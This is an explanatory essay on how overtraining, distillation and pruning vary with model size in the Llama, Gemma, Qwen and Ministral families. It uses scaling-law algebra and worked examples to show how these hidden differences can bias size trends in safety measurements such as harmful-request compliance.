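# Overtraining and distillation as hidden variables in comparisons of model size

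## What a comparison of model sizes takes for granted

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually release models in families of several sizes. Google's Gemma 2 family, for instance, has models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. AI safety researchers compare models within a family to learn whether a behaviour grows or fades as models get bigger. But models that seem to differ only in size often differ in training as well, because developers apply overtraining and distillation unevenly within a family. Overtraining means training a small model on far more text, relative to its size, than would make the most efficient use of computing power. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one.

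Suppose a researcher sends the same thousand harmful requests to the 8-billion-parameter (8B) and 70B models of one family. The 8B model complies with 30 per cent of them and the 70B model with 20 per cent (these numbers are invented). The researcher plots the two rates against the logarithm of size, draws a line through them, and reports that harmful compliance falls by about eleven percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. That slope is a size trend. If compliance had risen where the researcher expected a fall, the trend would usually be called inverse scaling. Even if the measurement is faultless, attributing the slope to size assumes that nothing else affecting compliance changed between the two models.

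### Parameters, tokens and loss

A model's size is the number of parameters it has, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the model and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the next token better. Loss, which measures how badly the model predicts, is the average over many tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 in natural logarithms corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent on the right token.

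Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant in shorter stages, where the developer trains it on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. Most of its refusal behavior comes from post-training. A model's recipe is everything about its training except its size: the token count, data, objective, post-training, and any larger model used as a teacher.

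### The 2022 formula and the rule of 20

Pretraining a model of N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who trains a larger model must therefore use fewer tokens. Until 2022 most developers favored larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had advised in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175B parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280B, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

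A DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

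E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from finite size, which a model of N parameters would have even if it were fully trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training, because the model has seen only D tokens and been adjusted a limited number of times. Both terms shrink slowly. Doubling the size removes about a fifth of the size term, and doubling the tokens removes a little less than a fifth of the token term.

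The compute-optimal choice is the pair of N and D that gives the lowest loss for a fixed product ND. Setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If the two exponents are equal, the ratio of the best D to the best N stays constant as the budget grows. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives this constant ratio as the reason for treating tokens per parameter as a measure of how well trained a model is, with the compute-optimal ratio as the baseline.

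The figure of 20 tokens per parameter came from two more direct estimates of the optimum by Hoffmann and colleagues, not from the formula. In one, they trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the other, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and estimated the size at which loss was lowest. The two estimates agreed closely. The training-length method put the optimum at 20.2 billion tokens for a 1B model, 205 billion for a 10B model, and 21.2 trillion for a model of a trillion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70B model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher, which is four times larger.

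The formula's results differ from those of the paper's other estimates. Because its exponents are unequal, the optimal number of tokens per parameter rises with model size. In the paper's appendix, the formula gives about 27 for a 1B model, 61 for a 67B model and 94 for a trillion-parameter model.

### What later refits changed

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) explained the discrepancy in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart, ran the same fit, and got different constants: E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The new constants imply an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the direct estimates, while the original constants imply about 70. Members of the DeepMind team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before it converged. Rounding added to the error, and putting the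 printed two-digit exponents into the optimality condition for a 70B model gives a ratio near 110.

The constants in the 2022 paper are now of historical interest, but its rule of thumb has held up. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, examined a different weakness, the paper's parameter counts, which can be read in three ways that differ by up to 15.2 per cent. The optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter under all three. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible curves fit the 2022 data better than the formula does and still lead to a similar split of compute between model size and training tokens.

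That evidence supports a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter for one set of training runs, but the best ratio can differ elsewhere. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives the optimal ratio from the formula's two coefficients, which shift with architecture and data, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek that found a lower ratio best for higher-quality text. The uncertainty also grows with scale. At budgets of 10^26 operations and above, their refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) refitted four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extrapolated to far larger budgets, the alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

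The most relevant criticism for comparisons within a family is that the 2022 formula adds the size penalty to the token penalty, so an extra trillion tokens lowers the loss of a small model by exactly as much as that of a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Skaling*, using grids of 404 and 134 training runs, and found that extra tokens help large models more. The additive formula fits well in the middle of the grid but is off by several per cent in the corners, where a model is very small or very large for its number of training tokens. Raising the summed penalties to a single fitted power removed most of that error. Heavily overtrained small models fall in one of those corners, which is a reason to treat the formula's predicted losses for them as rough.

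### Why developers overtrain small models

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 minimises training loss for a fixed training budget and leaves out what the model costs afterwards. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference, or running the finished model, on every request. Generating each token uses all of the model's parameters, so inference cost rises with size, and a popular model can easily cost more to run than it did to train.

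By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula and constants, a 40B model needs roughly 2.9 trillion training tokens to reach the loss that a 70B model reaches after 1.4 trillion. Training the 40B model takes about 18 per cent more compute, but it then uses about 43 per cent less for each token it handles. Handling a token in use takes about a third of the compute of training on it, so the smaller model makes up for the extra training compute after roughly 1.8 trillion tokens of use. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out the general case and concluded that a developer who expects around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the compute-optimal rule prescribes. At two thousand tokens per request, that is two trillion tokens, which is of the same order as the first estimate.

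*Language Models Scale Reliably With Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis et al., 2025) defines overtraining as training with more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. An overtrained model's loss keeps falling, but a larger model trained with the same compute would reach a lower loss. Overtraining is therefore different from overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it gets worse on new ones, and from fine-tuning for too long. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models and still saw improvement at 10,000 tokens per parameter, although they warn that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at such extremes.

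However, under Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, no amount of training text would bring an 8B model's loss down to Chinchilla's, because the 8B model's size penalty alone (0.173) exceeds Chinchilla's size and data penalties combined (0.157).

Overtraining has spread quickly. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, training data per active parameter in openly downloadable models has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. By August 2025, the ratio in recent models was about 20 times the 2022 optimum.

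### Distillation and structured pruning

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to match the output of a larger one, the teacher. The student may learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, or from text the teacher generated.

Structured pruning makes a smaller model from a larger trained one by removing whole layers, attention heads (the components that relate one token to others) or other units. The developer then usually trains the smaller model further to recover lost performance.

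Both methods save compute, and both can transfer other behaviours along with skill. An inherited behaviour is one that the small model gets from the larger model's weights, predictions or text, so its presence in the small model depends partly on the larger one.

### The assumption under test

The researcher with the two compliance rates assumed that only size varies within a family. The assumption is attractive because a family looks like a controlled experiment. One developer made all the members, gave them one name, and in most cases released them together with one report and a similar architecture. The members often share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and they accept the same test prompts. Downloading a family also costs far less than training a new set of models, which few safety researchers could afford at 70B parameters.

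The developer designed the model family as a product line. If training length, distillation or post-training changes along with size and also affects the behaviour being compared, it is a confounder, and the researcher wrongly attributes its effect to size.

Chinchilla and Gopher, which belong to different model families, show how much a score can change for reasons other than size. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with popular falsehoods. With no worked examples in the prompt, the 280B Gopher scored 29.5 per cent and the 70B Chinchilla scored 43.6 per cent. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as many tokens, and the team attributed its higher score to better modelling of the training data. That explanation is not certain, because Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly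 different mix of data. A comparison by size alone would leave out these differences and suggest that shrinking a model makes it more truthful. The two models had similar mean toxicity scores, 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, so a change in training recipe can affect one safety-relevant measure and leave another almost unchanged.

It is also unclear what holding everything else equal would mean. A developer can train every model in a family on the same number of tokens, as Meta did with Llama 2. Each model got two trillion, which by Epoch AI's count is 286 per parameter for the 7B model and 29 for the 70B. If the developer instead fixes the ratio of tokens to parameters, larger models get more text, and a 70B model gets almost nine times as much as an 8B one. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*,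 prove that runs at a single ratio make it very hard to separate the effects of size and tokens on loss, because the two rise together. In their experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, designs that varied size and tokens more freely gave better predictions of unseen runs in 97.3 per cent of comparisons. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of size therefore has to choose whether to fix tokens or tokens per parameter, and with a downloaded family the developer has already made that choice.

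## How the members of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen were trained

The models within Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen differ in more than size, and the other differences vary by family. Meta trained its 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter Llama 3.1 models on nearly the same amount of text, so the smaller models got more text per parameter. Google gave the Gemma 2 models broadly similar amounts of text per parameter, but it distilled the 2B and 9B models and trained the 27B from scratch. Alibaba's Qwen team trained its smallest Qwen2 model on more text than its largest.

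The table shows what the developers have disclosed and includes two later families for comparison. Tokens per parameter is the third column divided by the second. For example, Llama 3.1 8B has 15 trillion ÷ 8 billion = 1,875. T stands for a trillion tokens. "Up to" marks a maximum that the developer gave for a whole family, so a model's true ratio may be lower. Where a developer published only a rounded parameter count, the ratio is based on that.

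| Member | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Pruned or distilled, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | about 15T | about 1,875 | Not in pretraining; the 405B helped in post-training |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | about 15T | about 214 | As for the 8B |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 39 | Neither |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23B | up to 9T | up to 7,317 | Pruned, then distilled from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
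| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21B | up to 9T | up to 2,804 | As for the 1B |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.61B | 2T | 765 | Distilled, probably from the 27B |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.24B | 8T | 866 | Distilled from the 27B |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.23B | 13T | 477 | Neither in pretraining |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0B | 2T | 2,000 | Distilled, probably from the 27B |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.3B | 4T | 930 | As for the 1B |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2B | 12T | 984 | As for the 1B |
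| Gemma 3 27B | 27.4B | 14T | 511 | Probably neither in pretraining |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.5B | 12T | 24,000 | Neither |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 1.5B | 7T | 4,667 | Neither |
| Qwen2 7B | 7B | 7T | 1,000 | Neither |
| Qwen2 72B | 72.7B | 7T | 96 | Neither |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.5B | up to 18T | up to 36,000 | Text written by Qwen2 72B models in the pretraining data |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | up to 18T | up to 12,000 | As for the 0.5B |
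| Qwen2.5 3B | 3B | up to 18T | up to 6,000 | As for the 0.5B |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7B | up to 18T | up to 2,571 | As for the 0.5B |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14B | up to 18T | up to 1,286 | As for the 0.5B |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.5B | up to 18T | up to 554 | As for the 0.5B |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.7B | up to 18T | up to 248 | As for the 0.5B |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 8B | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B | approximate total only | not computed | Distilled from stronger models in post-training |
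| Ministral 3 | 14B, 8B, 3B | one run shared by all three | no single figure | Pruned in turn from Mistral Small 3.1, also the teacher |

### Families with the same text for every size

Llama 3.1 is the clearest case. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a pretraining corpus of about 15 trillion tokens and a total of 15.6 trillion for the 405B model. Because the token count is almost the same at every size, tokens per parameter is almost inversely proportional to model size. The 8B model gets nearly nine times as many tokens per parameter as the 70B and almost fifty times as many as the 405B.

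Only the 405B was trained on close to its compute-optimal number of tokens. Meta ran scaling experiments like those of 2022 on its own data, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, and extrapolated to the flagship's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The fit gave an optimum of 402B parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter, about double the 2022 figure. The loss curves get flatter around their minimum as budgets rise, so Meta could choose 405B without losing much. In the same fit, the optimal number of tokens grows as compute to the power 0.53, a little faster than the optimal model size, so the optimum for a smaller model is somewhat below 41 tokens per parameter. By Meta's fit, the 8B received at least 45 times its compute-optimal number of tokens and the 70B at least five times.

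Meta reports that it deliberately trained the smaller models "much longer than is compute-optimal" because they outperform compute-optimal models with the same inference cost. It also used the 405B to improve the 8B and 70B during post-training. The 405B, as the largest model in the family, could not get the same help. This account of post-training concerns the July 2024 models, which Meta numbers 3.1 but calls "Llama 3" throughout its report. Meta had released an earlier 8B and 70B in April, before the 405B.

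Some steps that Meta tried on both the 8B and the 405B Llama 3 models affected them very differently, so training the whole family identically would not have guaranteed identical effects. Ending pretraining with small amounts of high-quality mathematics and code raised the 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 24.0 per cent, but did almost nothing for the 405B.

*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) gives a trained-token count for each member, which is uncommon. The 1.5B, 7B and 72B models were each trained on 7 trillion tokens, and the 0.5B model on 12 trillion. The introduction mentions a dataset of over 7 trillion tokens for all models but doesn't note the exception for the 0.5B.

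The 0.5B's extra text also came from a different dataset. The Qwen team had relaxed its quality threshold to see whether more data would help, which increased the dataset from 7 to 12 trillion tokens. A model trained on the larger set did not perform significantly better, and the team kept the stricter 7-trillion-token set for the larger models to save compute. The 0.5B therefore differs from the 1.5B in size, training length and data quality. The 0.5B is about 1/145 the size of the 72B and was trained on about 250 times as many tokens per parameter.

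For Qwen2.5 the team expanded the dataset to 18 trillion tokens and released seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B. The architecture table in *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) doesn't list the number of tokens each model was trained on, though the Qwen2 table did. If every model saw the full dataset, the 0.5B reached 36,000 tokens per parameter. The team generated some of the pretraining text with Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematics version of it, particularly in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and used Qwen2 assistants to score and filter the rest. For the 0.5B model this is a weak form of distillation from a teacher 145 times its size, while the 72B model's teacher was a model of its own size from the previous generation.

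### Gemma, where the objective changes

Google DeepMind's report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives more precise parameter and token counts than Meta's. The 2B has 2,614,636,800 parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the 9B has 9,242,164,736 and was trained on 8 trillion, and the 27B has 27,227,718,144 and was trained on 13 trillion. These counts work out to 765, 866 and 477 tokens per parameter, a spread of less than a factor of two. The smallest Llama model is by far the most overtrained of its family, but in Gemma 2 the 9B has the highest ratio.

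The order of the first two depends on whether the parameter count includes the embedding, the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary. Gemma has a large vocabulary of about 256,000 entries, so the embedding makes up 23 per cent of the 2B's parameters, 10 per cent of the 9B's and 4 per cent of the 27B's. Leaving it out changes the ratios to 988, 961 and 499, which puts the 2B first.

Google's team says its small Gemma 2 models saw more than 50 times the compute-optimal number of tokens, but its own figures suggest about 40. In an experiment later in the report, the team treats 500 billion tokens as ten times the compute-optimal amount for a 2B model, so the 2 trillion tokens used to train the 2B are 40 times that amount. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter, applied to the exact sizes, gives 38 times for the 2B and 43 times for the 9B. The 2B reaches 50 only if its size is rounded down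 to 2 billion parameters, and the 9B does not reach it even with rounding. Estimates of the optimum vary by more than this discrepancy, which matters mainly because readers take the team's claim as a contrast with the 27B. By the same rule, the 27B received 24 times its optimum, so the whole family is heavily overtrained.

The Gemma 2 models differ in their training objective. The 27B learned by ordinary next-token prediction, while the 2B and 9B learned to match a larger model's probabilities. Google tested the effect of this difference by training a 2B model on 500 billion tokens, once from scratch and once with a 7B teacher. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 from scratch and 67.7 with the teacher, a difference that model size and token count would not reveal.

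The Gemma 2 report identifies the teacher only in passing, where the team explains that it chose a 7B teacher for the experiment to resemble its distillation from 27B to 9B. That remark does not identify the 2B's teacher. In *Scaling with Collapse*, a paper from the chip company Cerebras, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that the 27B taught both models when they add up the compute behind each. By their figures, the 2B's own training took 4.25 × 10^22 operations and the 27B's took 2.44 × 10^24, 57 times as many. The 2B's ratio of 765 tokens per parameter does not include the compute used to train its teacher.

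In post-training, Google fine-tuned the Gemma 2 models on answers written mostly by a larger model. It then scored their answers during training with a reward model about ten times the size of the model being trained. If the 27B went through the same procedure, its teacher came from outside the Gemma 2 family. So although the 27B had no teacher in pretraining, a larger model probably still influenced it.

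Gemma 3 keeps the approach, but its ratios of tokens to parameters vary more. In *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google reports 2 trillion training tokens for the 1B, 4 trillion for the 4B, 12 trillion for the 12B and 14 trillion for the 27B, including images. With the parameter counts that Bergsma and colleagues list, the ratios are 2,000, 930, 984 and 511 tokens per parameter, respectively. The 1B is now the outlier. Google refers to a recipe similar to Gemma 2's, with distillation, and Bergsma and colleagues again assume that the 27B taught the other three. Pooling the two generations to get more sizes would combine a 2B at 765 tokens per parameter with a 1B at 2,000, and text-only pretraining with pretraining on text and images.

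### Members made from other members

In September 2024, Meta added two small text models, 1B and 3B, to the Llama line. *Llama 3.2* (2024), the release announcement, presents them as lightweight models for phones and other small devices, alongside vision models of 11B and 90B. Meta produced the 1B and 3B differently from the Llama 3.1 models, though their sizes make it tempting to treat them as the small end of that series.

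Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama 3.2 models by pruning a larger model and then using distillation to recover the lost performance. NVIDIA's copy of the model card, a data sheet Meta publishes with each release, lists the teachers as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. During pretraining, the small models had to match the teachers' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. The card's sentence on pruning does not name the larger model, but the usual account is that it was the 8B. The copy on Replicate, a model-hosting service, gives the exact sizes as 1.23B and 3.21B and a total of up to 9 trillion tokens for both.

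These totals give the 1B and 3B the highest ratios in the Llama line, up to 7,317 and 2,804 respectively. These ratios are not directly comparable to the 8B's 1,875. If the 8B was the starting point, the weights that survived pruning had already been trained on about 15 trillion tokens before the count of 9 trillion began. A plot of a behaviour against size for the 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B therefore places two derived models next to two of the models they came from.

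Mistral applied the same idea to a whole family. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that the company pruned Mistral Small 3.1 to 14B and trained the result, then did the same at 8B and 3B, each time starting from the previous model. Mistral Small 3.1 was the teacher at every stage. The team treats the process as a single pass through its data with weights removed along the way, so no stage repeats text from an earlier one. The 3B has therefore been through the 14B and 8B training as well as its own, which gives it the longest history of the three. A separate token count for each model would not properly describe that history.

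A larger model can also inherit weights from a smaller one. Qwen2 includes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, here 14B of 57B. Yang and colleagues built it from the 7B model by copying that model's internal layers many times, shuffling the copies, and resetting half of the parameters in each expert at random. They then trained it on a further 4.5 trillion tokens. The second-largest member of Qwen2 is therefore partly an enlarged 7B, and a similarity between the two might come from shared weights.

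Mixture-of-experts models also complicate comparisons of model size, because their size can be counted in total or active parameters. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of third-party notes on Meta's next generation, gives 109B total parameters and about 40 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Scout, and 400B and about 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick. Both use 17B parameters per token. Scout was therefore trained on about 367 tokens per total parameter and Maverick on 55. Counting only active parameters, the two models are the same size, and the ratios are about 2,353 and 1,294.

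In Qwen3, the difference between model sizes is in post-training. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team attributes the performance of its 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B models to what it calls strong-to-weak distillation, which it presents as a way to build small models at much lower cost. Refusal behaviour comes mostly from post-training, so this stage matters a good deal to a safety comparison.

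### What the developers leave out

Several entries in the table rest on loose wording, which can hide large differences in training. The introduction to *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first Gemma generation, gives a single figure of up to 6 trillion tokens for the whole family. The report's section on training data gives separate totals of 3 trillion for the 2B model and 6 trillion for the 7B, the family's only two members. Applying the introduction's figure to the 2B would double its ratio of training tokens to parameters.

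A dataset's size can also differ from the number of tokens a model has processed, because a developer can run through the data more than once or stop partway. In the data behind its chart of open models, Epoch AI records that Skywork-13B's developer trained it on about 3.2 trillion tokens of a 6-trillion-token dataset. For the first generation of Qwen, Epoch AI had to assume a single pass through the data. For Qwen2.5, it takes the developer's phrase "up to 18 trillion tokens" as the full count, which gives the table's ratios of 554 for the 32B model and 248 for the 72B.

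Later papers tend to cite an upper limit on training tokens as an exact count. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025), for example, states without qualification that Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 18 trillion tokens. That may well be correct, but the developer gave that number for a dataset, not for this particular model.

Bergsma and colleagues trained their Celerity models at fixed numbers of tokens per parameter, and their main comparison includes only other families with sufficiently precise token totals. They object that Llama 3.2's total is given as "up to" a figure and that the dataset sizes for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 are approximate. They also find it unclear whether the smaller models in those families saw the full datasets used for the flagships. For a rough comparison, they assume that the smaller models did, in which case the smaller Llama 3 and Qwen3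 models would score well below what the Celerity trend predicts for the same compute. This does not show that the assumption is wrong, because heavily overtrained models are inefficient by definition and would fall below the trend even if they had been trained on every reported token.

In both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the smaller models have higher ratios than the larger ones, though the size of the difference is uncertain by perhaps a factor of two. For the Llama 3.1 8B to have the same ratio as the 405B, Meta would have had to train it on about 310 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of the corpus, and its own description of the smaller models rules that out. Even if the 8B had seen only half the corpus, its ratio would be more than four times the 70B's. The Qwen2.5 0.5B would match the 72B only if it had seen less than 1 per cent of the dataset. The difference within Llama 3.2 is less certain.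 The 1B's ratio is 2.6 times the 3B's if both saw the same amount of text, but most of that gap would disappear if the 1B saw only half as much, as the smaller member of the first Gemma family did.

Lineage is harder to bound in this way, because an unknown teacher can't be given a plausible range. Readers can reasonably guess the teacher of Gemma 2's 2B model. But the report doesn't name the larger model that wrote most of Gemma 2's post-training answers, and outsiders can't check its size or behaviour.

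The members of every family here therefore differ in more than size, but how they differ varies by family and determines which members can sensibly be compared. Gemma 2's 2B and 9B are fairly closely matched in tokens per parameter and training objective, though the 9B was trained on four times as much text. The 27B was trained with a different objective. Qwen2's 1.5B, 7B and 72B share a dataset and a token count, so their tokens per parameter differ by a factor of almost fifty. Llama 3.1's 8B and 70B also share a dataset and a token count, but their tokens per parameter differ by a factor of nearly nine, and the 405B was used in training both. Llama 3.2's 1B and 3B were made by pruning and distilled from two teachers, including the 8B already in the comparison.

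## How a hidden difference in training bends a size trend

How far training length distorts a size trend depends on how strongly it affects the behaviour and how closely it tracks size within the family. A simple linear model makes this exact. Let y be a measured behaviour, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model complies with, N the model's parameters and D its pretraining tokens, and suppose that

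y = a + b ln N + c ln(D/N)

The coefficient b is the change in y for each unit of ln N when tokens per parameter stay constant, and c is the change for each unit of ln(D/N) when size stays constant. Real behaviours may not follow straight lines, and a percentage can't leave the range from 0 to 100, so researchers often fit such models to log-odds instead, using the same algebra.

### The slope a family shows

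If the developer trains every member on the same D tokens, then ln(D/N) equals ln D − ln N, and the model becomes

y = (a + c ln D) + (b − c) ln N

A researcher who plots y against ln N therefore measures a slope of b − c. Data from that family cannot separate b from c, because ln(D/N) falls by one whenever ln N rises by one. If b is positive and c is larger than b, the measured slope is negative, even though larger models would show more of the behaviour at equal tokens per parameter.

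Take the invented compliance rates from earlier, 30 per cent for an 8B model and 20 per cent for a 70B, and suppose both models saw 15 trillion tokens. The two rates fix b − c at about −4.6 points per unit of ln N, and infinitely many pairs of b and c satisfy that. Three of them make very different predictions for a 70B model trained at the 8B's ratio of 1,875 tokens per parameter:

| b | c | Measured slope, b − c | Predicted compliance of the 70B at 1,875 tokens per parameter |
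|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0 | −4.6 | 20% |
| 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | 30% |
| 3 | 7.6 | −4.6 | 36.5% |

With b = −4.6, size alone lowers compliance. With b = 0, size has no effect, and the 8B complies more often only because it had nearly nine times as many tokens per parameter. With b = 3, larger models comply more often at equal tokens per parameter, and the researcher has the direction wrong. Training a 70B at the 8B's ratio would take 131 trillion tokens. Training an 8B at the 70B's ratio would take far less compute, since it needs only 1.7 trillion tokens, and the three rows predict that this model would comply 30, 20 and 13.5 per cent of the time.

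Some families do not train every model on the same corpus. In general, the measured slope is b + gc, where g is the slope of ln(D/N) against ln N within the family. Statisticians call the extra term, gc, omitted-variable bias. A shared corpus gives g = −1. The published parameter and token counts give about −0.19 for Gemma 2, −0.37 for Gemma 3 and −1.08 for Qwen2, where the smallest model was trained on the most text. If b and c were both 5 points, the measured slope would be about 4 points per unit of ln N for Gemma 2 and slightly negative for Qwen2, even though the behaviour responds to size and training length in the same way in both families. These figures leave out distillation.

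A related problem affected earlier research on scaling. Hoffmann and colleagues object that Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 advice favoured large models, used one token count and one learning-rate schedule for every model. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. A model partway through a run scheduled for 130 billion tokens therefore has a higher loss than it would if the run had been planned to end at that point. This made shorter training look less effective than it was, which contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than training data.

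### Two meanings of "all else equal"

In terms of ln N and ln D, the model is y = a + (b − c) ln N + c ln D. The slope b − c is therefore the effect of size at equal tokens, while b is the effect at equal tokens per parameter. Both are correct measures of the effect of size.

Holding tokens equal suits a developer who has a fixed corpus and must choose between training an 8B and a 70B model on it. Holding tokens per parameter equal suits a forecaster who expects the next, larger model to be trained on proportionally more text, as the compute-optimal rule recommends. A researcher could also hold compute equal, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they varied model size within fixed budgets. Tokens then fall as size rises, and the slope is b − 2c.

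A slope measured under one pattern of training can give wrong predictions under another. In the second row of the table, where size has no effect of its own, the measured trend predicts that a 700B model will comply with about 9 per cent of harmful requests. But if the developer trains the 700B model on ten times as much text as the 70B model, compliance stays at 20 per cent. The error is c times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3c, for every tenfold increase in size.

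The choice can also change a researcher's estimate of how much effort safety requires as models grow. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) calls parameter count alone an ambiguous measure of capability. It models the effort needed to hold a risk at a fixed level as proportional to N^α and compares it with a budget proportional to N, so an exponent below 1 means that safety takes a shrinking share of the budget as models grow. If the budget grows as some other power of N, that power becomes the threshold. Pretraining compute is proportional to N in a family with a shared corpus and to N² in a family with a fixed ratio, so with an exponent of 1.5, safety effort would grow faster than pretraining compute in the first family and more slowly in the second.

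A family of models trained at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters measures b directly, because ln(D/N) is constant, but it can't measure c. Kricheli and colleagues identified the same problem for loss. When D = kN and the two exponents are equal, the size and token penalties merge into a single term, (A + Bk^−α)/N^α, and the data determine only the sum in brackets. Of 24 published designs they checked, 13 failed their test for separating the two coefficients, and three of those used a single ratio. They add that most of the failures missed by less than a factor of four, which leaves the split between size and data poorly determined but doesn't make the fit useless.

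### A worked example with loss

The size of the bias depends on c, which could differ for every behaviour. A useful reference point is a behaviour that depends only on pretraining loss, however the model reached that loss.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one corpus, with the same tokenizer and architecture. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks, including trivia, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On four of the harder benchmarks, every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. An overtrained small model can pass such a threshold at a size where a compute-optimal model would still score at chance, which makes the ability seem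 to need fewer parameters.

Du and colleagues also took losses and scores from the published charts of the first LLaMA models, and most of the points fell on one curve. The exception was the 65B model early in training, which scored lower than smaller models at equal loss. None of the 12 benchmarks measures refusal, deception or any other safety behaviour, so the assumption that models with equal loss behave alike is hypothetical for those.

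Under that assumption, the 2022 formula can convert each Llama 3.1 model into a compute-optimal equivalent, the model that would reach the same loss at 20 tokens per parameter. With the published constants, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens has a size penalty of 0.175 and a token penalty of 0.084, totaling 0.259. A model trained at 20 tokens per parameter reaches that total at about 60B parameters. For a 70B model trained on the same text, the penalties are 0.083 and 0.084, and the equivalent is about 255B parameters.

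The two models differ in nominal size by a factor of 8.75 but in equivalent size by a factor of only about 4.25. On a logarithmic scale, the second gap is about two thirds of the first. If behaviour depended only on loss and changed linearly with the logarithm of equivalent size, its slope against the logarithm of nominal size would be about two thirds of the slope at a fixed ratio. In the linear model, that corresponds to c = b/3.

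Loss falls as models grow, whether the developer fixes total tokens or tokens per parameter. So if a behaviour rises or falls steadily with loss, overtraining the smaller models on a shared corpus can flatten its size trend but can't reverse it. The trend could reverse only if the behaviour also depended on training length in some way that loss doesn't capture.

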